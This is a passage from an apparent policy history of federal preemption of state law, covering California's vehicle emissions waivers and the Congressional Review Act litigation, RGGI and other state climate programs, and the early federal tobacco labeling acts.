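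General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the resulting lawsuit on the administration's side. They argued for a single national standard under federal control but did not endorse the proposed freeze. General Motors left the case in November 2020, within weeks of Joe Biden's election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor followed early in 2021. Their withdrawals suggest that they cared at least as much about working with whoever would write the next rules as about any particular view of state power. The companies that had settled with California also wanted certainty, but they had judged that the state would still be regulating after the administration left office.

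### Reinstatement and the fuel companies' lawsuit

The Transportation Department repealed its preemption regulation in December 2021. In March 2022, EPA reversed its withdrawal of the 2013 waiver and put the waiver back into force. EPA concluded that it should not have relied on the 1975 act, which is not among the three grounds on which it may refuse a waiver, and that it had no justification for abandoning its earlier interpretation of the state's need.

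Ohio and other Republican-led states sued, as did companies that make gasoline and other liquid fuels. The states argued that the Constitution forbids Congress to give California a power that it denies to other states. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 2024. It dismissed the fuel companies' claims because the companies had not shown that a ruling in their favor would help them. Carmakers had already planned their vehicles through model year 2025 and might keep building the same cars even without California's rules.

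The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* in June 2025, by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the rules were meant to reduce gasoline use, so removing them would probably increase gasoline sales. Even a small increase was enough for the companies to sue. The Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful.

*Diamond* weakened the kind of deal that California made with carmakers in 2009 and 2019. Such a deal can remove carmakers' reason to sue, but fuel producers are not part of it and lose sales if it succeeds. After *Diamond*, fuel producers can more easily challenge a waiver that carmakers accept.

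### How Congress voided three waivers in 2025

By then the federal government had turned its attention to California's newer rules. Advanced Clean Cars II required electric, hydrogen and plug-in hybrid vehicles to make up 35 percent of carmakers' sales of 2026 models in the state, rising to 100 percent in 2035. Advanced Clean Trucks required truck makers to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks. The Heavy-Duty Omnibus rule mainly cut nitrogen oxides from truck engines. The Biden administration's EPA had granted waivers for all three, two of them in its final weeks.

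Toyota and Detroit's three large carmakers lobbied Congress and the White House for relief, according to Reuters' *US Sues California Over Zero Emission Vehicle, Greenhouse Gas Rules* (2026). One of the three was Ford, which had sided with California in 2019. Its settlement with the state over annual improvements had not committed it to supporting an end to gasoline cars.

In February 2025 EPA sent the waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act rather than trying to withdraw them itself, as it had in 2019. Withdrawing them would have required a reasoned decision and probably years of litigation, and a later administration could have reversed it.

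The act, passed in 1996, requires agencies to submit new rules to both chambers of Congress. Members then have a limited time to propose a joint resolution disapproving a rule. Most controversial bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate indefinitely. The act limits debate on these resolutions, so a simple majority can pass them. If the president signs the resolution, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect.

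The agency then may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorizes it in a later statute. Without this bar, an agency could reissue a rejected rule at once and make Congress vote again. But the act does not define "substantially the same." If California required all new cars to be zero-emission by 2038 instead of 2035, a future EPA could not be sure it was free to grant a waiver. Congress could pass a statute allowing one, but that would usually take 60 votes in the Senate, while a resolution rejecting a rule takes only a simple majority.

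The central legal question was whether a waiver was a "rule". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2023 that it was not and repeated that view in March 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agreed in April.

Federal administrative law distinguishes rules, which generally set policy for the future, from orders, which resolve particular matters such as a license application. The Government Accountability Office classified a waiver as an order because EPA, in deciding a waiver request, applies the Clean Air Act's tests to one state. It added that even if a waiver were a rule, the Congressional Review Act would not cover it, because the Act excludes rules of "particular applicability" and a waiver concerns one named party.

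Supporters of repeal emphasized that a waiver for California influences what manufacturers build for the whole country and that other states can copy the standards it permits. Those effects are real, but EPA had never before treated them as decisive. Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025) points out that the agency had consistently said waivers were not rules, including during Trump's first term.

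After majority votes on the chamber's procedure, Republican senators proceeded despite the parliamentarian's objection. The Senate passed the resolution against Advanced Clean Cars II by 51 votes to 44, and 35 Democrats had voted for it in the House. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the resolution against the Omnibus rule, whereas in 1967 California's members from both parties had defended the state's exception. Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12, 2025.

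California and a coalition of other states sued the same day in federal court in northern California. They argue that EPA misused the act by relabeling its orders as rules, and that Congress exceeded its constitutional powers and intruded on those of the states. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025) quotes the government's reply: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law."

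The hardest part of California's case is that both chambers passed the resolutions and the president signed them, the same steps by which any bill becomes law. Courts rarely examine whether the Senate followed its own rules of debate. Even a judge who agreed that EPA should never have submitted the waivers would have to decide whether that error affects a law Congress then passed. The case was still pending in early November 2026.

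### Washington turns to the older waivers

California responded to the resolutions by returning to earlier standards that they did not cover. In September 2025 the Air Resources Board adopted emergency regulations to keep the earlier Advanced Clean Cars program, now known as Advanced Clean Cars I, in force for cars and to restore older limits for truck engines. The state needs a clear standard to certify new models for sale, so uncertainty over which one applied could have disrupted the market. Governor Gavin Newsom had also ordered the board to begin work on a successor to Advanced Clean Cars II.

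The fallback was less strict. Its required annual improvements had ended with the 2025 models, and Bill Magavern of the Coalition for Clean Air, an advocacy group, told the Los Angeles Times that companies were already meeting the standards. But as long as the older waivers remained in effect, California kept both an enforceable program and the legal basis for a new one.

On March 12, 2026, the federal government sued to block the older program too. It revived the argument that the 1975 fuel-economy act preempts California's carbon dioxide limits and zero-emission vehicle sales requirements. A win could block these rules even if every Clean Air Act waiver survived, because EPA's waivers lift only the Clean Air Act's own preemption. California can cite the 2007 rulings, but trial court decisions do not bind other judges.

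EPA opened a second attack on June 12, a year to the day after Trump signed the resolutions. It sent Congress four more waivers, which Holland & Knight lists as:

- The 2009 waiver for greenhouse gases from cars.
- The 2013 waiver for Advanced Clean Cars I.
- The 2022 decision that restored parts of the 2013 waiver.
- A waiver issued in January 2025 for lawn and garden equipment.

The 2013 waiver also covers limits on smog-forming pollution, so repealing it would have affected more than climate policy. Soon afterwards, EPA submitted two more waivers, for ocean-going vessels and harbor craft.

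California sued on June 22 in federal court in Washington, D.C. The California Attorney General argued that the states, through their senators, had accepted fast votes on federal rules but had never agreed to let Congress use them against state rules. The state also warned that if Congress did not vote, EPA might claim that relabeling the waivers as rules allowed it to revoke them without giving California the notice and chance to correct problems that federal law guarantees to license holders.

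### Judge Howell's injunction and the appeal

In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell granted a preliminary injunction on September 2, an order that preserves the existing situation while a case continues. She described "purposeful agency action to tell Congress one thing while operating differently elsewhere". EPA wanted Congress to treat the waivers as rules but did not accept what that would mean for its own procedures. Howell also said the agency had urged the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink", as Reuters reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026).

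A legal commentary published by Mondaq sets out her reasoning. The Congressional Review Act uses a narrower version of the definition of a rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, so a decision that is not a rule under the general statute can't be one under the Congressional Review Act. According to their own text, the waivers were not rules, and the Congressional Review Act covers only rules of general applicability.

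EPA also argued that the court could not hear the case, because section 805 of the Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of actions taken under the Act. Howell read the section more narrowly, because EPA's reading would let an agency put its decisions beyond review by choosing a label for them. She did not believe that Congress had created such a large exception in 1996 without saying so and that nobody had noticed it for thirty years.

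She ordered EPA to stop reclassifying the waivers and to restore the situation before June 12 as far as it could. The order did not bar Congress from voting. On September 11 she also ruled against the submission of the vessel and harbor-craft waivers.

The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Fuel-industry groups, which had joined the case on EPA's side, also asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse Howell's rulings. Their main argument is that judicial review is barred (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). On November 4, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republican senators also argued that Howell had usurped the Senate's authority over its own procedures.

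Their complaint is stronger against a court that blocks a vote than against one that reviews an agency's paperwork, and Howell's order was directed at EPA. But such an order would have nearly the same effect as blocking a vote if the Senate will use the fast procedure only after EPA submits a waiver as a rule. The appeals court will have to decide whether section 805 covers EPA's submission.

Meanwhile, delay helped California. Senators had expected to vote on some of the four waivers in September but did not. Officials said that by early November the Senate had effectively run out of time under its rules (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). By then, California had asked Howell for a final judgment voiding EPA's action. The appeal could still decide whether an administration may try the same method again on these or other waivers.

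### Agreements with truck makers

California had tried to protect its truck rules by contract before Trump returned to office. In July 2023 the large truck manufacturers signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the Air Resources Board, agreeing to follow the state's standards even if California lost its authority to impose them. The board gave them more time to prepare for new rules and loosened its limits on nitrogen oxides.

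The carmakers' 2019 agreements ran until they expired as planned in 2026. The truck agreement broke down within about two months of the 2025 resolutions. In August 2025 the Justice Department told truck makers to stop following it, saying it violated federal law. Daimler, Volvo, Paccar and International then sued California, because the state could withhold approval for their new models while the federal government called their compliance illegal. The Justice Department joined their suit, and California filed a separate one for breach of contract.

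On October 31, 2025, Judge Dena Coggins barred California from enforcing the agreement while the litigation continued, according to *Gavin Newsom's "Clean Truck" Mandate*, an account by Flanakin, an opponent of the rules. The dispute is over whether the agreement was voluntary or whether the state used a contract to enforce standards that federal law preempts. The promise to comply even if California lost a waiver was the most valuable part of the agreement for the state, and also the part most open to the preemption objection.

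Other lawsuits over the truck rules continued in 2026. In June the Air Resources Board told a federal judge that the 2025 resolutions were unconstitutional and that its truck rules should still take effect (Setty 2026, *Calif. Fights Federal Moves To Nix Its Truck Emissions Regs*). In July the Justice Department intervened in another case against the truck rules.

### How long California held the authority

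The table shows when California had permission to set greenhouse-gas standards for cars, up to November 4, 2026. For the 2019 withdrawal and the 2022 reinstatement, it uses the dates they took effect.

| Period | Position | Length |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 to December 2005 | California passes the Pavley law and writes its limits | 3 years 5 months |
| December 2005 to December 2007 | The state waits for EPA's decision | 2 years |
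| December 2007 to June 2009 | EPA refuses the waiver | 1 year 6 months |
| June 2009 to November 2019 | Authority in force, extended in 2013 | 10 years 5 months |
| November 2019 to March 2022 | EPA withdraws it | 2 years 4 months |
| March 2022 to November 2026 | Authority back in force, under challenge | 4 years 8 months |

California held the authority for about 15 years, and EPA refused or withdrew it for almost four years. The waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II, the state's most ambitious car rule, lasted less than six months before Congress voided it.

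The total overstates how much California's own limits governed what carmakers built, because for most of the decade after 2009 companies could comply by meeting the federal standards instead. It also leaves out the effect of uncertainty. Carmakers plan so far ahead that a threat to withdraw a waiver can change what they build while the waiver is still in force.

California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars did not survive its first change of party in the White House, when the Trump administration withdrew the 2013 waiver. By November 2026 the restored waiver had survived almost two years of Trump's second term, but only with the help of a preliminary injunction, and California was without the newer program it had meant to put in its place.

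The national standards that grew out of the Pavley law did not last either. The first Trump administration weakened them in 2020, the Biden administration tightened them again, and in February 2026 EPA repealed them along with the finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Congress wrote California's limits on smog-forming pollutants into the Clean Air Act in 1990 but never did the same for the state's greenhouse-gas limits, so the national standards rested on agency regulations that the next administration could rewrite.

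## State climate policy beyond cars: lasting state programs without a federal climate statute

Congress has never passed a law capping carbon dioxide emissions from cars or any other source. In the 2000s, several states limited emissions from power plants and factories, partly to cut pollution and partly to give Congress a model. The federal bill that supporters hoped would follow passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. Most of the state programs are still running, and some are stricter than when they began.

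### A carbon cap for northeastern power plants

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), the country's first mandatory market in permits to emit carbon dioxide, began in 2009 with ten states. It covers fossil-fuel power plants of at least 25 megawatts. Each state issues a limited number of permits, called allowances, and each allowance lets a plant emit one short ton (2,000 pounds). According to RGGI, plant owners must hold enough allowances to match their emissions over three years. They can buy allowances at quarterly auctions or from each other, and an allowance from any member state is valid in all of them.

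Allowance costs favor cleaner plants. If an allowance for one ton costs $20, a coal plant that emits about one ton per megawatt-hour pays about $20 in allowances for each megawatt-hour, while an efficient gas plant that emits 0.4 tons pays $8. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first, so gas plants run more and coal plants run less.

The first cap, 188 million allowances a year, had little effect because emissions soon fell well below it. The states cut the cap for 2014 from 165 million to 91 million. The 2026 cap for the ten original members is 78.5 million, equal to about 5 percent of what American power plants emit. Under changes that RGGI announced in July 2025, the cap will fall to 69.8 million in 2027 and to about 9 million in 2037, 89 percent below the 2025 level. But the states will sell extra allowances if prices rise past set levels, and if buyers took all of these every year,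 the cut would be 60 percent.

Changes of governor have disrupted RGGI more than changes of president. New Jersey left after 2011 under a Republican governor and returned in 2020 under a Democrat. Virginia joined in 2021 and left in 2023 under another Republican, although a court found the withdrawal "unlawful and without effect", according to *Virginia rejoins RGGI* (2026), a notice from ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets. The next governor, Democrat Abigail Spanberger, signed a budget law in February 2026 ordering state agencies to rejoin, as ICAP's *Virginia enacts legislation to rejoin RGGI* (2026) reports. Virginia rejoined on July 1, bringing the current membership to eleven. Pennsylvania adopted a rule to join in 2022, but lawsuits kept it out and the state repealed the rule in 2025.

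Power-plant emissions in the member states have fallen by roughly half since the program began, according to Resources' *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements*. The Acadia Center, which campaigns for the program, puts the decline at 40 percent and the auction proceeds at more than $11.4 billion in *Virginia is for Lovers, and RGGI is for Lower Energy Costs*. Neither percentage isolates RGGI's effect. Power-plant emissions nationwide also fell by about a third over the same period, mainly because gas and renewable energy replaced coal.

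The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) can cause leakage, in which plants outside the capped region produce more electricity, and more emissions, as capped plants cut back. *Beneficial Leakage* (Fell and Maniloff, 2015) estimated that a quarter of the apparent reduction had leaked. Total emissions still fell, because the plants that made up the difference were cleaner. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) again found that RGGI reduced coal power in member states while gas plants in surrounding states produced more.

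A study co-written by Munasib compared the member states with a weighted mix of other states (the synthetic control method) and found lower emissions from coal but no overall fall in emissions from electricity. New York's grid operator found no leakage, according to Power Magazine's *NYISO*. RGGI probably reduced coal use, but its effect on total emissions is less certain because it started just as cheap shale gas was making coal uncompetitive throughout the region.

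### California's carbon market and the renewable power requirements

California went further and covered most of its economy. AB 32, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed in 2006, required the state to return its greenhouse-gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. The Air Resources Board wrote rules for particular industries and in 2013 opened a carbon market. The market covers large factories, power plants and, since 2015, fuel suppliers, which together account for roughly three-quarters of the state's emissions. Companies that import electricity must also surrender allowances for the emissions from producing it, which limits the kind of leakage RGGI faces.

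California's emissions fell below the 1990 level in 2016, four years early, and by 2023 they were about 16 percent below it. The carbon market does not explain the whole decline, because the state was also tightening its car standards and requiring more renewable power.

The program has survived several challenges. In 2010 voters rejected a ballot measure to suspend AB 32. In 2019 the first Trump administration sued to break the link between California's market and Quebec's, arguing that the state was conducting its own foreign policy. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020. The legislature has since extended the market to 2045.

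Renewable power requirements spread more widely than carbon caps. More than half the states have adopted them, including Texas, where Governor George W. Bush signed one into law in 1999. A typical law makes electricity suppliers get a set share of their power from sources such as wind and solar. If the share is 30 percent, a supplier that sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year must hold 3 million certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable power, or pay a penalty for any shortfall.

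Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have linked roughly half of the growth in American renewable power since 2000 to these requirements, but a smaller share in recent years. Falling costs and federal tax credits would have led companies to build some of the same wind and solar farms anyway, so the link does not prove that the requirements caused the growth. Texas met its goals years ahead of schedule and later phased out its requirement.

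### What states would have traded away in 2009

In January 2007, ten large companies, including General Electric, DuPont and Duke Energy, joined four environmental groups to form the US Climate Action Partnership, which called for a mandatory federal cap on greenhouse gases. Power companies build plants that last for decades, so they wanted to know what carbon would cost. They also wanted a say in how Congress distributed emissions allowances, which would be worth many billions of dollars.

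On June 26, 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill close to the partnership's proposals. The bill, named after its sponsors, Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, would have cut emissions from covered sources to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050. Companies would have received most of the allowances free in the early years. The bill also included a national requirement for renewable power and energy efficiency.

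In return, states would have suspended their carbon caps from 2012 through 2017. RGGI and California's planned market would have stopped, and the RGGI states would have lost their auctions. But the bill would have given states a share of the federal allowances and let companies exchange state allowances for federal ones. States could have kept their renewable power requirements, efficiency rules and car standards. The bill would also have taken away much of EPA's authority over greenhouse gases from the sources the bill capped.

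The right to resume state caps in 2018 would not, by itself, have let states reduce national emissions. Suppose a state forced its plants to emit 10 million tons less than they would under the federal cap alone. Those plants would need 10 million fewer federal allowances and could sell the spare ones to plants elsewhere, leaving the national total unchanged. To reduce that total, the state would have had to buy federal allowances and leave them unused.

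The bargain failed in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes. The country was in a deep recession, and senators from coal and manufacturing states in both parties objected to higher energy prices. BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican working on a compromise, withdrew in April. The remaining sponsors then published a draft that would have banned state carbon markets permanently. Democratic leaders gave up in July without a floor vote.

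State caps also gave industry less reason to negotiate than California's car standards had, because a state's cap covers only the power plants inside it. The owner of a coal plant in Ohio paid nothing under RGGI and could gain if electricity prices rose in the member states. Such companies worried more about federal regulation under the Clean Air Act, which a group of states had made possible by winning a lawsuit two years earlier.

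### From Massachusetts v. EPA to the repeal of the endangerment finding

Massachusetts and eleven other states, along with cities and environmental groups, challenged EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act and that EPA had to decide on scientific grounds whether they endanger the public. The Court also found that Massachusetts could sue over the loss of its coastline to rising seas, which made it easier for states to bring such cases.

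In December 2009, EPA issued its endangerment finding, which concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations. The Obama administration based national car standards on the finding and then moved to regulate power plants under another section of the Clean Air Act.

EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015 gave each state a target and aimed to cut power-plant emissions to 32 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. EPA calculated the targets partly by assuming that power companies would replace coal with gas, wind and solar, and states could comply through carbon markets like RGGI. The Cato Institute's *Review Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, a critical assessment, notes that RGGI's founders always meant it as a national model and that EPA cited it as one.

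The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which Republican-led states had brought, the Court ruled 6–3 that EPA could not set limits by requiring a shift from coal to other sources. The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. By then the industry had passed the plan's 2030 target because coal had become more expensive than its competitors.

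The second Trump administration used the same doctrine against the endangerment finding. EPA repealed the finding on February 12, 2026, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for road vehicles. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007 and that EPA ignored the scientific evidence.

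Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal of the endangerment finding on February 18, and 24 states, along with cities and counties, filed a second case on March 19. The D.C. Circuit has moved slowly. Menton, who supports the repeal, notes in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) that an April 22 order set deadlines only for preliminary motions. As of mid-August, the court still had not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on October 5 the court refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal during the litigation. The repeal therefore remains in effect.

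The repeal's legal basis affects how long it could last. A later administration can reverse a decision based on EPA's judgment of the science, but if the Supreme Court agrees that the agency lacks the power to limit greenhouse gases from transportation, only Congress could restore that power. Harvard's Salata Institute has warned that a ruling for EPA could permanently bar future administrations from limiting those emissions, according to ECNS's *U.S. states contest Environmental Protection Agency's rollback of greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2026).

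### Executive Order 14260 and the climate superfund laws

As the federal government withdrew from climate regulation, it tried to stop states from regulating in its place. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14260, which directed the attorney general to act against state laws that burden domestic energy production. Like the December 2025 order on state AI laws, it did not override any state law by itself and relied on lawsuits.

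The order named two laws, in Vermont and New York. Both are modeled on the federal Superfund program of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste sites. Vermont passed the first climate version in May 2024, after severe floods the previous summer. New York followed in December with a law that would have charged fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years for roads, drains and other public works. It divided the bill among companies that the state held responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions each between 2000 and 2024, in proportion to their emissions. A company responsible for 4 percent of the covered emissions would have owed $3 billion, or $120 million a year. The state would not have had to prove that the company had broken a law.

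Two federal judges struck down the New York law within a month. Judge Brenda Sannes ruled on August 31, 2026, in a suit by 22 states and several industry groups, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled on September 23 in a suit by the federal government. Both relied on a 2021 appeals court decision that New York City could not use state injury law to recover climate damages from oil companies. The state argued that it sought only compensation for past emissions. As Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* explains, Castel held that charging companies for their worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, which a state may do only where the Clean Air Act allows it. Both judges also found that charging foreign producers would intrude on the federal government's power over foreign affairs.

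New York had cited the repeal of the endangerment finding in its defense, arguing that if EPA no longer regulated greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, the state's opponents could not treat the act as a complete federal system that left no room for state law. Sannes answered that preemption depends on the statute Congress wrote, not on how EPA uses it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026).

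Her answer is strongest if EPA has authority and has chosen not to use it. It would be harder to defend if the courts accepted the agency's claim that it never had that authority, at least for vehicles. If the administration won both arguments, cars would face no federal greenhouse-gas limits, and states could not charge fuel producers for climate damage.

New York appealed both rulings on October 23, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). Vermont's law remained in effect in the fall of 2026 while a federal judge considered suits by business groups and the Justice Department. At a March hearing, Vermont argued that it was raising revenue and protecting its residents, as states have always done. The Justice Department's lawyer replied that nobody could trace a flood in Vermont to oil from Texas or Saudi Arabia, as WTOP News' *Vermont defends its landmark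 climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reports.

Thirteen other states considered similar laws in 2026, according to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026). As of September, legislators in Washington and Connecticut still planned to introduce bills despite the rulings, according to Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026).

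### California's climate disclosure laws

California's two climate disclosure laws, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, reach far more companies outside the state than its carbon market does. They apply to companies that do business in California, wherever they are based. SB 253 requires those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse-gas emissions each year, first from their own operations and the energy they buy, and later from their suppliers and customers as well. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. A company cannot comply by reporting only on its California offices, so the laws produce information about businesses nationwide.

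The federal Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees what public companies tell investors, adopted a narrower disclosure rule in March 2024. It suspended the rule within weeks because of lawsuits and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it. California's laws therefore face no federal disclosure rule that could displace them.

Their main legal problem is the First Amendment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the laws force companies to speak on a controversial subject. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked SB 261 during an appeal but left SB 253 in force. It heard arguments on both laws in January 2026. The Air Resources Board set August 10, 2026, as the first deadline for emission reports.

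### Suncor v. Boulder County

States and cities have also sued oil companies. Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, claiming that the companies had misled the public about the dangers of fossil fuels and should pay part of the cost of fires, floods and heat. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court with the Trump administration's support. More than 30 similar suits are under way.

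At the argument on October 5, 2026, Boulder described its case as an ordinary suit over deception and local injuries, while the companies called it an attempt to regulate pollution from the whole world. The description mattered because, as National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains, earlier decisions limit a state's ability to apply its own law to pollution from elsewhere. Justice Kavanaugh repeatedly cited four of those decisions, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*.

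Justice Kagan asked whether the companies' argument would also have barred the state lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Their lawyer answered that smokers had suffered more direct injuries from more traditional deception. Kagan was not persuaded, noting that Boulder's complaint also "talks a lot about misrepresentations" (Woodruff 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*).

Some justices doubted that the Court could hear the case before a trial. Justice Alito, who owns oil company shares, did not take part, so the other eight could also split evenly. The Court had not ruled by November 20. That day, Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) wrote in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* that its decision could decide whether New York's superfund law survives. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Aspen Public Radio, 2026) describes several possible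 outcomes, and the last column of the table shows what they could mean for the superfund laws.

| Outcome | Boulder's suit | Superfund laws |
|---|---|---|
| The Court finds the appeal premature | Continues in Colorado | No direct effect, and New York must still overcome the 2021 decision |
| The justices divide 4 to 4 | Continues under the Colorado ruling | No national precedent |
| Boulder wins on the main question | Continues | New York gains an argument on appeal, though its law does not depend on deception |
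| The companies win on broad grounds | Probably ends, along with many similar suits | Harder to defend in any state |

### Did the states force national policy or replace it?

*Massachusetts v. EPA* is the best evidence that states forced national policy. Without it, EPA would not have had to consider greenhouse gases, and there would probably have been no national car standards to negotiate in 2009. But the states won under a statute Congress had passed decades earlier, and the resulting regulations lasted only as long as presidents and courts supported them. RGGI influenced the design of the Clean Power Plan, which never took effect.

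State carbon caps have lasted, but so far they have not led to a federal cap. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law Congress has passed, relied mainly on tax credits for clean energy and set no national limit on carbon dioxide. Congress cut many of those credits in 2025.

The state programs have been more durable. RGGI and California's carbon market have continued through every change of control in Washington since they opened, and both have become stricter. But they only partly substitute for federal law. The Kleinman Center's *Self Imposed Emission Limits* points out that the states most willing to adopt such limits tend to have lower emissions and lower costs of reducing them. States that depend heavily on coal, which have much more to cut, have mostly stayed out.

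The events of 2009 and 2010 offer little support for a stronger version of the substitution claim, that state programs made a federal law less likely by reducing the pressure for one. Many House members from states with carbon programs supported the House bill, and much of the decisive opposition came from senators whose states had no such program.

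## Tobacco: an early federal override, a settlement won by the states, and a federal law in 2009

Congress took away much of the states' power over cigarette labels and advertising in the 1960s, when a few states had only begun to use it. In the 1990s the states instead sued the industry, in the cases Justice Kagan mentioned in the Boulder argument, and they reached a settlement in 1998. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking.

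### The labeling acts of 1965 and 1969

In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking was a serious enough health hazard to warrant "appropriate remedial action". The Federal Trade Commission soon issued a rule under which companies would have to disclose on packs and in advertisements, from January 1965, that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". New York passed its own law in 1965, and other states considered rules on labels or advertising.

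Congress acted before these rules could take effect, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992). The commission postponed its rule for six months at Congress's request. In July 1965 Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health". The warning did not mention death or cancer. The act barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements.

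The companies got one mild warning for the whole country and kept their advertising free of warnings. The federal ceiling was weaker than the rules it displaced, though most of those rules had not yet taken effect. The label also helped the companies in court, where they could argue that smokers had known the risks.

The limits on regulating cigarette advertising were due to expire in July 1969. As the date approached, the Federal Trade Commission revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. California's senate voted to ban all cigarette advertising, in print as well as on the air.

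Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. The act required a new label stating that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette commercials from the air starting in January 1971. The ban also helped the companies in one way. Since 1967, federal regulators had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give time to antismoking messages, and most of these messages disappeared along with the commercials.

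The 1969 act gave federal regulators more freedom, and the Federal Trade Commission extended the warning to print advertisements in 1972. But the act restricted the states further. The 1965 act had barred them only from requiring a "statement" in advertisements. The 1969 act barred any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that state law imposed on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes. A state could no longer ban cigarette billboards to protect health, even if it did not regulate the wording of advertisements.

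### What smokers could still sue over

In the 1980s, courts began to disagree about whether the clause also blocked lawsuits by smokers. Rose Cipollone, who began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one company, Liggett, had broken promises in its advertising about the safety of its cigarettes. The jury awarded her estate nothing because it held her 80 percent responsible for her illness.

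The U.S. Supreme Court decided that the 1965 act stopped only legislatures and agencies from requiring warnings, so it did not block damages suits. Justice Stevens concluded that the words "requirement or prohibition" in the 1969 act covered damages awards as well as regulations, because an order to pay damages can change a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation. Smokers could no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that the companies had undermined the federal warning by playing down the dangers.

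They could still sue a company for breaking an express promise, for lying about material facts or for conspiring to hide them. The duty not to deceive applies to every business, so Stevens did not treat it as a rule "based on smoking and health". Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion. Three more would have let all the claims proceed and two would have barred every claim based on conduct after 1969, so the position of Stevens's group decided the result.

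Cipollone's family dropped the case later in 1992 and collected nothing. But the decision still allowed claims of fraud and conspiracy, and evidence for them soon became public.

### Mississippi's theory and the industry's documents

By 1994 the tobacco companies had not paid damages to a single smoker. They outspent the people who sued them and persuaded juries that smokers had chosen to take the risk. Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, tried to avoid this defense by suing on behalf of the state, which had not chosen that risk. Mississippi paid part of the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In the suit, filed in May 1994, Moore argued that the companies had profited from their product while leaving taxpayers with much of its cost, and should repay it.

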